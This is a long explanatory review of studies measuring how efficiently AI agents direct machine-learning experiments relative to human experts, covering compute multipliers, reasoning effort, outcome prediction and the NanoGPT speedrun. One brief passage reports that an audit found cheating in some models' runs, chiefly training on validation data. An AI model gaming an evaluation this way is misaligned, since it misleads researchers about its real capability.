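| Opus 4.7 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23.1 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Human experts | 48.8 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

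Opus 5.5 proposed about half as many experiments as the experts and a little over a quarter as many as GPT-4. But o1 proposed fewer than Opus 5.5 and was among the least efficient models. GPT-4 and o1 ended with the same average score, although GPT-4 proposed almost four times as many experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 proposed about the same number, but Opus 4.7's multiplier was four times GPT-5's.

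Almost every run uses its full 40 GPU-hours, so an agent that runs fewer experiments generally runs larger ones rather than using less compute. Excluding rejected proposals, Opus 5.5's experiments took about 1.7 GPU-hours on average and the experts' about 0.9. The multiplier measures how early in the run a score appears, and an agent can reach that score early with a few large experiments or many small ones.

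The counts also depend on how an experiment is defined. Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment, while humans typically tested a single change at a time. For example, asking the Coder to train with five different learning rates counts as one experiment in a single request, but as five when each rate is requested separately.

A further test showed that the number of training runs can matter little. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself, writing and running its own code with the same GPU budget. This end-to-end agent made roughly three times as many training runs as the version that worked through a Coder, but about half as many attempts, in the sense of scored solutions. Its efficiency multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 of the version with a Coder.

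That test checked whether separating the two roles had held the models back. There was no sign that it had, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two multipliers runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible. The end-to-end agent was also cheaper, at $101 per run in model fees compared with $190, and slightly more prone to act on random changes in the validation score. An agent seems to launch more training runs when they are easier to launch, whether or not it learns more from them.

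### What happens within a run

The models differ more in whether they keep improving late in a run than in how many experiments they run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often struggled to get beyond their first working solution and spent the rest of the budget varying its settings. This resembles o1's early stalling on PaperBench. o1 could be inefficient even with so few experiments because it kept searching around a poor starting point.

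In the earlier studies, humans started slowly and overtook the agents later. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that the experts would overtake the newest models with more GPU time. But the experts' results varied widely, so the question remains open for budgets well beyond 40 hours.

Humans were better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If repeated runs differ by 0.3 points, a gain of 0.2 from one run is weak evidence of improvement, and an agent that accepts it may base its next experiments on a change that had no effect.

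Repeating experiments uses GPU time, so skipping repeats can be worthwhile when most changes have large effects. Skipping them becomes riskier as improvements shrink towards the size of the noise. Models that skip repeats and still beat the experts must be saving compute elsewhere, perhaps by choosing better changes to try.

The humans also cancelled more experiments in progress. The best expert attempts averaged 5.4 cancellations, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. One reason is that an agent that bundles several ideas into one experiment cannot drop the worst without losing the rest. Fable 5.1 typically cancelled an experiment only when it found a bug.

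Models of middling ability had the most trouble choosing which solution to submit, while the strongest and weakest models had the smallest selection gaps. The weakest models' attempts were probably all about equally poor, so they may have had little to lose by choosing badly, whereas a model that produces both good and bad solutions can lose a lot. o3 was the worst at choosing. It sometimes picked solutions whose validation scores poorly predicted their test scores, and sometimes passed over its best solution.

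### When the agent cannot see a score

In all the results above, the Researcher received a reliable validation score after every attempt. But researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation data, scores or scoring code. The task description included only the fact that a hidden score existed and enough context for the Researcher to do more than guess.

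Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores and would presumably have done worse without them.

Both models built their own test data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. In the language-selection example, the equivalent mistake would be testing on unfiltered web pages when the hidden test uses clean text. A model would then learn to predict menus and spam, and its measured progress would be largely useless on the hidden test.

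If the drop is real, roughly half of the models' efficiency depends on seeing each attempt's score. An agent that could fully predict the results of its experiments would have lost much less efficiency. But Opus 5.0 without a visible score still did far better than Opus 4.5 with one, so picking the highest-scoring attempt can't explain the whole difference between them.

### Doubts about the measurement

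Each of the eight tasks needs only one GPU, and scoring has little noise and typically takes less than ten minutes. Frontier research uses far more hardware per experiment and often lacks a clean measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that these differences may inflate the multiplier. They rated their tasks as messier than those in an earlier benchmark by the evaluation group METR (7.5 versus about 3.7 on a 16-factor scale), but they also say that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

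The benchmark is also limited to measuring serial compute. The Researcher has one GPU and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same GPU, not finishing in the same time with half as many GPUs. An AI company runs many experiments at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think it likely that efficiency with parallel compute is growing even faster, but they did not measure it. Slower growth is also plausible, because skill at learning from each result helps less when a hundred experiments start before any results arrive.

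The confidence intervals are wide because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks to average over. The intervals also don't account for variation among experts, because the calculation resamples tasks and model runs but treats the experts' results as fixed. A different group of 24 experts could have set a higher or lower standard, which would have changed the figure of 2.30.

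The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because a weak group of experts or an odd selection of tasks would shift most models' multipliers in the same direction. Jaffe and Sherburn varied their analysis in many ways, including comparing every model directly with the experts, and the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The change of pace appeared in 82% of resampled datasets when they left out the two newest models, and in at least 91% in the other variations. Still, the faster trend covers less than a year of releases, and it could slow again.

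The setup may also have suited the models better than the people. The monitor rejected over ten times as many proposals from the best expert attempts as from Opus 5.5, usually because the description left out necessary details. The experts improved with practice, and their rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence of a handicap, but they do suggest that the setup partly tests skill at writing instructions for a coding agent.

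The models compare far more favourably on cost. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. The price of one expert run would pay for 32 runs with Opus 5.5, from which one could keep the best. Those runs would use 32 times as much GPU time, so this is an advantage only where human time is scarcer than GPU time.

Cheating could also produce high scores without good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model audit every run, then manually checked everything it flagged. They found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The most common violation elsewhere was training on the validation data.

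### Research taste or optimising a metric

Whether this skill should be called research taste is open to dispute. The term usually includes knowing which problems deserve attention, but in this benchmark someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. A model can do well by being very good at raising a given number. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problems in their own definition of research taste and say they do not measure it. They add that if the unmeasured abilities improve more slowly, forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the pace of progress. They also acknowledge that the best solutions came from adapting known methods, which a later section discusses.

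Secondhand summaries can blur the distinction between directing experiments and directing research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses of experimental research taste for the claim that AI's ability to direct its own research doubles every three months. An agent that receives a problem, a dataset and a score directs its experiments, but not its research in the wider sense. The two abilities differed in Hall and Myers's own political science test, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

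Research on ideas in other fields has found something similar. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches far less well. However, this comparison measures resemblance to human work, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against a model.

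Human opinion is an imperfect way to judge research proposals because researchers disagree. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic collected AI safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals, keeping to cases where people tended to agree. Even so, it estimated that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. A measured score avoids such disagreements, which is the main argument for Jaffe and Sherburn's approach. But a measured score covers only the part of research that comes after people have agreed on what to measure.

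Within that part, the label matters less to whether agents rely on search or reasoning. Optimising a metric with less than half the compute the best expert used is still a large reduction, and it has to come from choosing experiments or learning from them, because everyone used the same Coder.

### Learning from trials outside machine learning

The multiplier does not separate prior knowledge from skill at learning from results. Researchers in other fields do this by removing the names from a problem so that prior knowledge does not help.

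*LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives language models 55 design problems, mostly in biology, such as choosing the conditions for growing cells or formulating nanoparticles. The language model proposes a design and receives a score in each of up to 30 rounds. The score comes from a statistical model fitted to published results, because real laboratory experiments would be slow.

Comparing only final scores would hide much of the difference in efficiency. *Introducing LEAPBench*, by the benchmark's maker, Pareto, describes ranking models either by their best score at the end or by the area under the curve of the best score so far, which rewards reaching a good design early. The two rankings had different winners on 53% of the biology problems. In many cases the two winners ended within 1% of each other, but the winner by area had typically reached its best design after 7 rounds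 and the winner by final score after 15.

Pareto also compared the models with GP-UCB, a standard statistical method that uses no language model. GP-UCB fits a smooth surface to the results so far, then tries the point where the predicted score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. The UCT formula for tree search uses the same idea. Without information about what the variables meant, no language model consistently beat GP-UCB. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a better curve than GP-UCB on 64% of the problems, but this lead was not statistically significant.

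Telling the models what the variables meant did not reliably help. It improved results on the ten education problems, where published opinion agrees with what works, but more often worsened them in biology. On six biology problems whose most commonly published design is not the best one, models that knew the subject kept returning to the common design even as another scored higher. Whether prior knowledge saves or wastes trials therefore depends on whether it is right. The results on these six problems need some caution because a statistical model of the published data determined which design was best.

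*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) suggests why language models gain so little without prior knowledge. Three models had to find the lowest point of unfamiliar mathematical functions, starting from ten random trials. Under every prompt, including instructions to behave like a statistical optimiser, the models proposed points close to the best one so far. That worked on functions with many acceptable low points. On physical design problems, where the best point is isolated, all three models did worse than CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adjusts how widely it samples as it goes. AIDE's greedy search has the same weakness, but here it comes from the models' own proposals.

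It may be possible to train models to learn efficiently. Pareto trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on more than 5,000 records of such searches, rewarding it for reaching good designs early. The trained model improved on 14 of 21 unseen problems. Chance alone would produce at least 14 improvements about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Together, these results make it likely that the efficiency gains in machine-learning research owe a lot to prior knowledge. A model that designs training data can draw on prior knowledge that repeated text loses its value and that spam does harm, while a method like GP-UCB could propose a filter only if someone had listed it as an option. The inference is uncertain because the comparison covers different fields and mostly different models, and because newer models may also have become better at learning from trials. The LEAPBench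 leaderboard does include Opus 4.8, which did not beat the human experts in machine learning either.

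## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Newer models know more than older ones and also think differently, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of thinking. A cleaner test uses the same model and changes only how long it thinks.

### Two ways to save an experiment

Thinking can lead an agent to a more informative experiment. Suppose a classifier scores poorly and the agent does not know whether it needs more data or a larger network. It could test both at full scale, or it could train the current network on half the data. If the score barely drops, more data is unlikely to help much, and the agent has ruled out a whole group of ideas with one short run.

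An agent can also skip a run if it can predict the result well enough. The accuracy it needs depends on how much compute the run takes and how often its ideas work. Suppose 30% of an agent's ideas help, each helpful idea is worth as much as 10 GPU-hours of other work, and a test takes 2 GPU-hours. An average idea is worth testing, because its expected benefit is 3 GPU-hours, which is more than the 2 the test takes.

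Now suppose the agent first predicts whether each idea will help, and is right 80% of the time for good and bad ideas alike. Out of 100 ideas, it wrongly rejects 6 of the 30 good ones and correctly rejects 56 of the 70 bad ones. A rejected idea has a 6 in 62 chance of helping, so the agent should skip the test, which would take 2 GPU-hours and return about 1 on average. Testing only the other 38 ideas uses 76 GPU-hours instead of 200 and finds 24 of the 30 good ones.

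At 60% accuracy, an idea predicted not to help still has a 22% chance of helping, which makes it just worth testing, so the prediction saves no tests. In this example, accuracy must exceed about 63% before it does. But a weak prediction is still useful when the agent has more ideas than it can test. At 60% accuracy, 39% of the ideas predicted to help will do so, so a fixed number of tests finds 30% more improvements than if the agent chose ideas at random.

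### One model at four levels of thinking

Jaffe and Sherburn ran this test with Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, within the usual 40 GPU-hours. They also tried a version at maximum effort in which the scaffold forced the model to keep thinking during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Thinking during a training run uses no additional GPU time.

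The table shows the results relative to the best human experts, with averages per agent run in the last two columns.

| Setting | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Final score | Experiments proposed | Experiments cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 1.07 | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
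| Maximum effort, forced thinking | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 | 22.9 | 3.40 |

The intervals for the lowest and highest settings do not overlap, which is good evidence that thinking improves efficiency. The differences between adjacent settings are less certain. The number of experiments rose by a third between low and medium effort, then fell slightly while the multiplier kept rising. Since the GPU budget was the same throughout, the later gains must have come from better experiments or from stopping poor ones sooner.

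The table seems to show that forced thinking made the model about 1.6 times as efficient as ordinary maximum effort. In an analysis that used the same six tasks for every model, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the ratio at 1.38 (95% CI 0.86–2.18). That interval includes 1, so forced thinking may not have been any more efficient than ordinary maximum effort.

Forced thinking also raised the total cost of a run, including GPU time, by 53%. If the 1.38 estimate is right and costs are spread evenly over a run, reaching a given score would take 28% less GPU time but cost about 11% more. Forced thinking would be better value in larger experiments, where GPU time makes up most of the cost. In this test, Opus 5.0 with forced thinking was statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5 in the ordinary scaffold but cost 42% more.

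Jaffe and Sherburn found that the additional thinking changed how the model worked. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature much more widely. It also cancelled almost three times as many experiments as at ordinary maximum effort, which brought it closer to the experts' 5.4 per run. The test cannot show which of these habits helped. Wider reading, for instance, gives the model more knowledge as well as more time to reason.

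On FML-bench, agents' token use was unrelated to their results. But the comparison was between different agents that used their tokens in different ways, so it is weak evidence about whether a single agent would do better with more time to think.

### How well models predict the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn's test of predicting validation scores, described earlier, used the 1,173 experiments from 120 runs by models and human experts on four of their tasks.

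Scores on different tasks have different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had changed by an average of 0.02 between experiments and the prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5. They capped scaled errors at 2 so that a few large misses would not dominate the average.

Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the lowest possible error at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The real minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the Coder can also implement the same description in slightly different ways.

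On the fitted trend, models have closed half the gap between an error of 0.608 and the minimum of 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. Measured from the stronger of the two simple guesses, they have closed about 43% of the gap. They predict much better than a simple rule, but their error is still almost twice the minimum.

Progress has also been slow. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend 90% of the gap would not close until October 2030. The compute multiplier has recently doubled every three months, so better score predictions probably explain only part of the recent gain in efficiency. But the two scales are hard to compare, and a small gain in accuracy can matter a lot near a break-even point like the one in the example above.

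### Comparing candidates without running them

An agent choosing what to run next may only need to know which candidate is better, without predicting an exact score.

In 2025 most language models could not predict which of two published research ideas would perform better in experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether models could pick the method in each pair that had won on more benchmarks. Unmodified models such as o3 did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs was right 77% of the time.

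Training the model on its own written reasoning, instead of on the outcomes alone, left its accuracy at 48%. The gain therefore came from exposure to past results, and the written reasoning added nothing. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five specialists 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, but the specialists' score shows that experts also find the task hard.

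*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used complete programs instead of published ideas. The researchers formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that agents wrote for 26 MLE-bench tasks. Given both programs in a pair and a report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked the better one 61.5% of the time.

Running both programs and choosing the one with the higher validation score was right only 72.2% of the time, because validation scores predict test scores imperfectly. A few seconds of thinking therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as hours of execution did.

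Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of thinking on a smaller set of pairs, where the model's accuracy was 61.3% with thinking and 55.9% when it answered at once. Removing the description of the data while still showing the code lowered the thinking model's accuracy about as much, to 56.7%. The task was harder with more candidates. When the model ranked five programs, it put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

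The most recent models do better on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working programs for eight Kaggle tasks, then ran each changed program once. Five models predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the exact change. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 changes analyzed, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%.

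These percentages may be higher than an agent would achieve in practice. Bansal and colleagues wanted a mixture of outcomes, so in half of the cases they asked for changes that would make the score worse. Telling a good change from a deliberately bad one is probably easier than ranking several changes that were all meant to help.

Predicting how much a change would affect the score was harder. Bansal and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 if the predictions and results have a perfect linear relation and 0 if they have none. Opus 5.5 reached 0.49 overall, but ranged from 0.94 on classifying abusive comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

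A plausible argument can be wrong, as it was in one experiment on classifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small, and expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

More thinking helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest effort, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

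A simple calculation gives an estimate of how much such a rise would help. If predictions and results are roughly normally distributed, the idea a model ranks highest will on average improve on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea would. For Opus 5.5, maximum effort would raise this share from 59% to 70%. That is a useful improvement for a few minutes of thinking, but an agent that ran only its top-ranked idea would still miss almost a third of the available gain.

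### Past results can help more than longer thinking

Kaggle programs are small, so a wrong prediction about one wastes little compute. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about training and running language models, using 2,653 real experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. For one set of experiments, which changed how a 100-million-parameter model was trained, they varied how long Opus 5 thought and whether it could read the results of earlier experiments.

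They measured how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Without earlier results, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. With earlier results, the correlation was 0.892 even at low effort. Other models showed the same pattern, and the weakest of 13 models did better with earlier results than the strongest did without them.

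Opus 5 gained little from more effort, but its judgement was already much better than chance. In another test on the same set, it chose three of 16 proposed changes to run. The best of three random choices fell short of the best available change by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. When Opus 5 chose without records, the shortfall was 0.0028, and with records it was 0.0007. The model's existing knowledge and reasoning therefore removed almost four-fifths of the loss from choosing at random, and the records removed most of the rest.

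In one case, reasoning about the training setup gave a clearly better prediction than relying on similar experiments. Switching to an optimiser called Muon had usually helped in other setups, so a statistical method that averages the most similar past results predicted an improvement. But the new setup already used Muon. Opus 5, with no records of past experiments, predicted that the change would worsen the score by 0.035, and the score worsened by 0.036.

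The records themselves come from experiments. Each one in this set took about 18 GPU-hours, so the 320 that the model was given took more than 5,000. That much compute is easier to justify if the results can be reused. Wang and colleagues found that records from four other training setups raised the average correlation in a fifth setup from 0.63 to 0.73, even though the model was given no results from the fifth.

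### Agents that predict before they run

Several groups have tested whether prediction saves experiments in practice by building it into a research agent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an agent's candidate plans and code, along with solutions the agent had already run, and pick the most promising candidate to run next. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, this raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. A version that could also run small pilot experiments before choosing reached 0.729.

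Both versions matched the unguided agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours, so thinking alone saved more than a third of the execution time. The further gain from pilot experiments suggests that thinking works better alongside them than as a replacement for them.

Zheng and colleagues made a similar change to AIDE. Their agent writes ten candidate improvements, predicts which will do best and runs only that one. In three runs on each of five tasks, it reached its best result in a sixth of AIDE's time and finished ahead of about 6% more of the human entrants. The speed-up is large for predictions that are right only about 60% of the time, but it fits the earlier example, in which a weak forecast helps an agent that has more ideas than it can test. With so few tasks and runs, the sixfold speed-up is very approximate.

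*MLE-World* goes further and sometimes lets the agent continue from a predicted result without running the program. A small model predicts everything the program would print, including error messages and the validation score. The agent still runs the program if the model's confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new best. Across five ways of using the predictions, this cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40% with no clear loss in results.

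That predictor had learned from about 500,000 earlier programs on the same 17 tasks. It matched the real output for 78% of new programs on those tasks, but for only 53% on three tasks absent from that data. Much of what it saves on a familiar task therefore depends on experiments that other agents had already run.

### Where more thinking stops helping

The benefit of more thinking is best established for strong models that work within a GPU budget and can see a score. The benefit is much smaller when the model lacks a fact that only an experiment could supply, as in Wang and colleagues' test. More thinking can even hurt results when a time limit covers both thinking and experiments, as it did for MLEvolve at maximum effort.

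Predictions also become less reliable when an agent uses them for a long time. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training language models. They estimated that testing every proposal in a typical training process would require 25,600 tests, which could take more than a million GPU-hours. Instead, they had a second language model predict the results from records of past experiments, and used its predictions as the reward.

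As training went on, the proposals became less like those in the records, and more of them were ones the predictor overrated. When the records were not updated, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records. A research agent that always follows its own predictions runs the same risk, because the ideas it favours include those it is most wrong about.

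Research also involves choices that no quick experiment can settle, such as which project to start. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether more thinking helps with such choices, using the researchers' preferences between safety proposals described earlier. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 48% of the pairs at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, well below the 77% estimated for humans. When it scored each proposal separately, its agreement rose from 46% to 58%.

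Of the five models, only Fable 5 improved with more effort in both versions of the test. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the evidence for Fable 5's gain is tentative. At every effort level, most models did about as well as guessing.

Part of the problem was that the models judged proposals by how well they answered the question Baig and colleagues had used to generate them, despite instructions not to focus on this. They did so especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, more than Fable 5 gained on the whole benchmark by thinking at maximum effort.

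## What kind of improvements the attempts find

An agent that mostly searches close to what it already knows should find better settings and new combinations of published techniques, and hardly ever a method that nobody has described. Researchers who examined agents' successful attempts found roughly this pattern. But most successful human work on the same problems follows it too, so the result is weaker evidence of search than it first seems.

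### Labels for 540 submissions

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the solutions that models submitted on their eight tasks into four classes. A tuned solution follows an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings. A composed solution combines published components in a way not found in the literature, but leaves each component essentially unchanged. A modified solution changes the structure of at least one component, and an invented solution has a component not found in the literature.

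If the task is to select training text in nine languages, trying several thresholds for a published spam filter would be tuning. Combining that filter with a published rule for balancing languages would be composing, and rebuilding the filter to compare each page only with others in the same language would be modifying.

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5.0, with web access for checking the literature, to label 30 submissions from each of 18 models, drawn evenly from each model's best, middling and worst runs. It classed none of the 540 submissions as invented, and it found no inventions among about 1,600 single experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs. Those experiments included failed and rejected ones, so the models were not having original ideas and then dropping them.

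The mix of submissions changed with efficiency. Most were tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, which needed more than twice the best expert's GPU time, while most were composed in every group above that level. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one modified submission out of 30.

The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented, so the absence of invention does not separate models from experts on these tasks. But there were only 24 experts, so 8% is about two submissions, and the experts' true rate of invention could be as high as 12%. For the models, zero in 540 suggests a rate below 1%. A budget of 40 GPU-hours and a fixed score also favour methods already known to work.

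Composed solutions are hard to explain as undirected search. If a field has 50 known techniques and a good solution combines four of them, there are 230,300 possible combinations. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run. Unless good combinations are very common, an agent that finds a good one within 24 experiments must have ruled out nearly all the others without running them, a judgement that testing five learning rates doesn't require. The shift from tuned to composed work therefore suggests that the more efficient runs relied more on knowledge and reasoning, although newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

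Based on the labels, Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend they report may slow if further gains require novel ideas or surprising borrowings from other fields, since the best submissions used neither.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a longer history of what people and agents find. Contributors compete to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Each record starts from the code of the one before. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

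In April 2026 METR classified every speedrun record by how non-obvious the idea was. Shallow changes include upgrading a software library or changing one setting. Moderate changes, such as increasing the amount of data per training step in three stages, require expertise. Deep changes are novel or use an idea from another area in an unexpected way, and breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. The Muon optimiser, which came out of the speedrun and was later used in much larger models, counts as a breakthrough.

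Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speedup of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold in total. Speedups multiply, so deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One record gained 30% mainly by moving to a newly released library. People working without agents also got most of their progress from ideas that were not especially original. But easy ideas to borrow from elsewhere became scarcer, and a third of the later records rested on an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with only one of the first 20. A single researcher made these judgements with help from a coding agent, so the boundaries between levels are rough.

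Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four were shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. One combined several GPU operations into one. Another came from a system called Station, which also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that agents are less original than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. The contest's history also omits the agents' failed attempts and how closely people guided them.

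Agents of the previous generation could not reproduce most of the human progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speedup of the next. If the human contributor had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reached 9.6 minutes would have recovered 20% of the speedup. Without hints, none of the four models tested, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, recovered more than 20% on average.

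The agents struggled even when the prompt described the human contributor's change in detail, so part of their difficulty was writing working code. With 20 attempts per run, making 20 separate edits to the starting program generally worked at least as well as building on earlier edits. Neither kind of search could help much when the models rarely produced a working improvement.

### Seven hundred changes, twenty kept

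In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy used autoresearch, his simple hill-climbing agent that did well on some FML-bench tasks, to improve code that trains a small language model. Each attempt trained for about five minutes on one H100. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%, or roughly half a percent per change.

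The changes that worked included an extra multiplier in the attention calculation and new values for the constants of a standard optimiser. One kind of change was just a different random seed, which is better described as luck than as an improvement in method. Karpathy said the gains were real and added up, and that he had not found them by hand, but he did not consider the work groundbreaking research.

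About 97% of the attempts failed. One would expect a high failure rate from an agent that cannot predict what will work, but also from a sensible agent with five-minute tests, because it is seldom worth thinking hard about whether to run such a short test. Seven hundred of these runs take about 58 GPU-hours, not much more than the 40 that Opus 5.5 used to run two dozen much larger experiments.

A shallow change can still be valuable. Cunningham and Shetty mention an agent that achieved a 142-fold speedup on a graph problem in another benchmark by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard linear algebra library. Longer-run gains from such changes depend on how many are left.

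### When the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty model this with a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only part of the tree. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach. If people spend x_H on the problem and agents spend x_A, the share still undiscovered is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find the improvements they can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

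Suppose that an agent can find only half of the possible improvements, but finds those five times as fast per dollar as a person does. With rates of 1 and 0.2 per $1,000, the agent has found 32% of all improvements after spending $1,000, and the person 18%. At about $3,300, each has found 48%. Doubling that budget to $6,600 raises the agent's share by only 2 percentage points, to 50%, while the person's rises to 73%.

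The model implies that each new generation of agents brings a burst of easy progress that soon fades, and that a research group should spend on agents first and then on people. It leaves out two things that might weaken this conclusion. Human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to find, and researchers can focus on promising areas instead of finding improvements at random. Easy improvements, the model's "low apples", are those the agent can make, and they need not be shallow ideas.

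Cunningham and Shetty estimated agents' reach in March 2026 only loosely, putting it at about one week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

In July 2026, METR turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as a person who spends the same amount. To estimate the human cost of improving the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% speedup took very roughly 16 hours of labour, or about $2,500.

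Six models then tried to improve record 78, whose training run took about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again, so they had only selected lucky runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting one. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Those gains equal one or two typical human contributions.

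The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, though the small size of the speedups does not. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000 in labour, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

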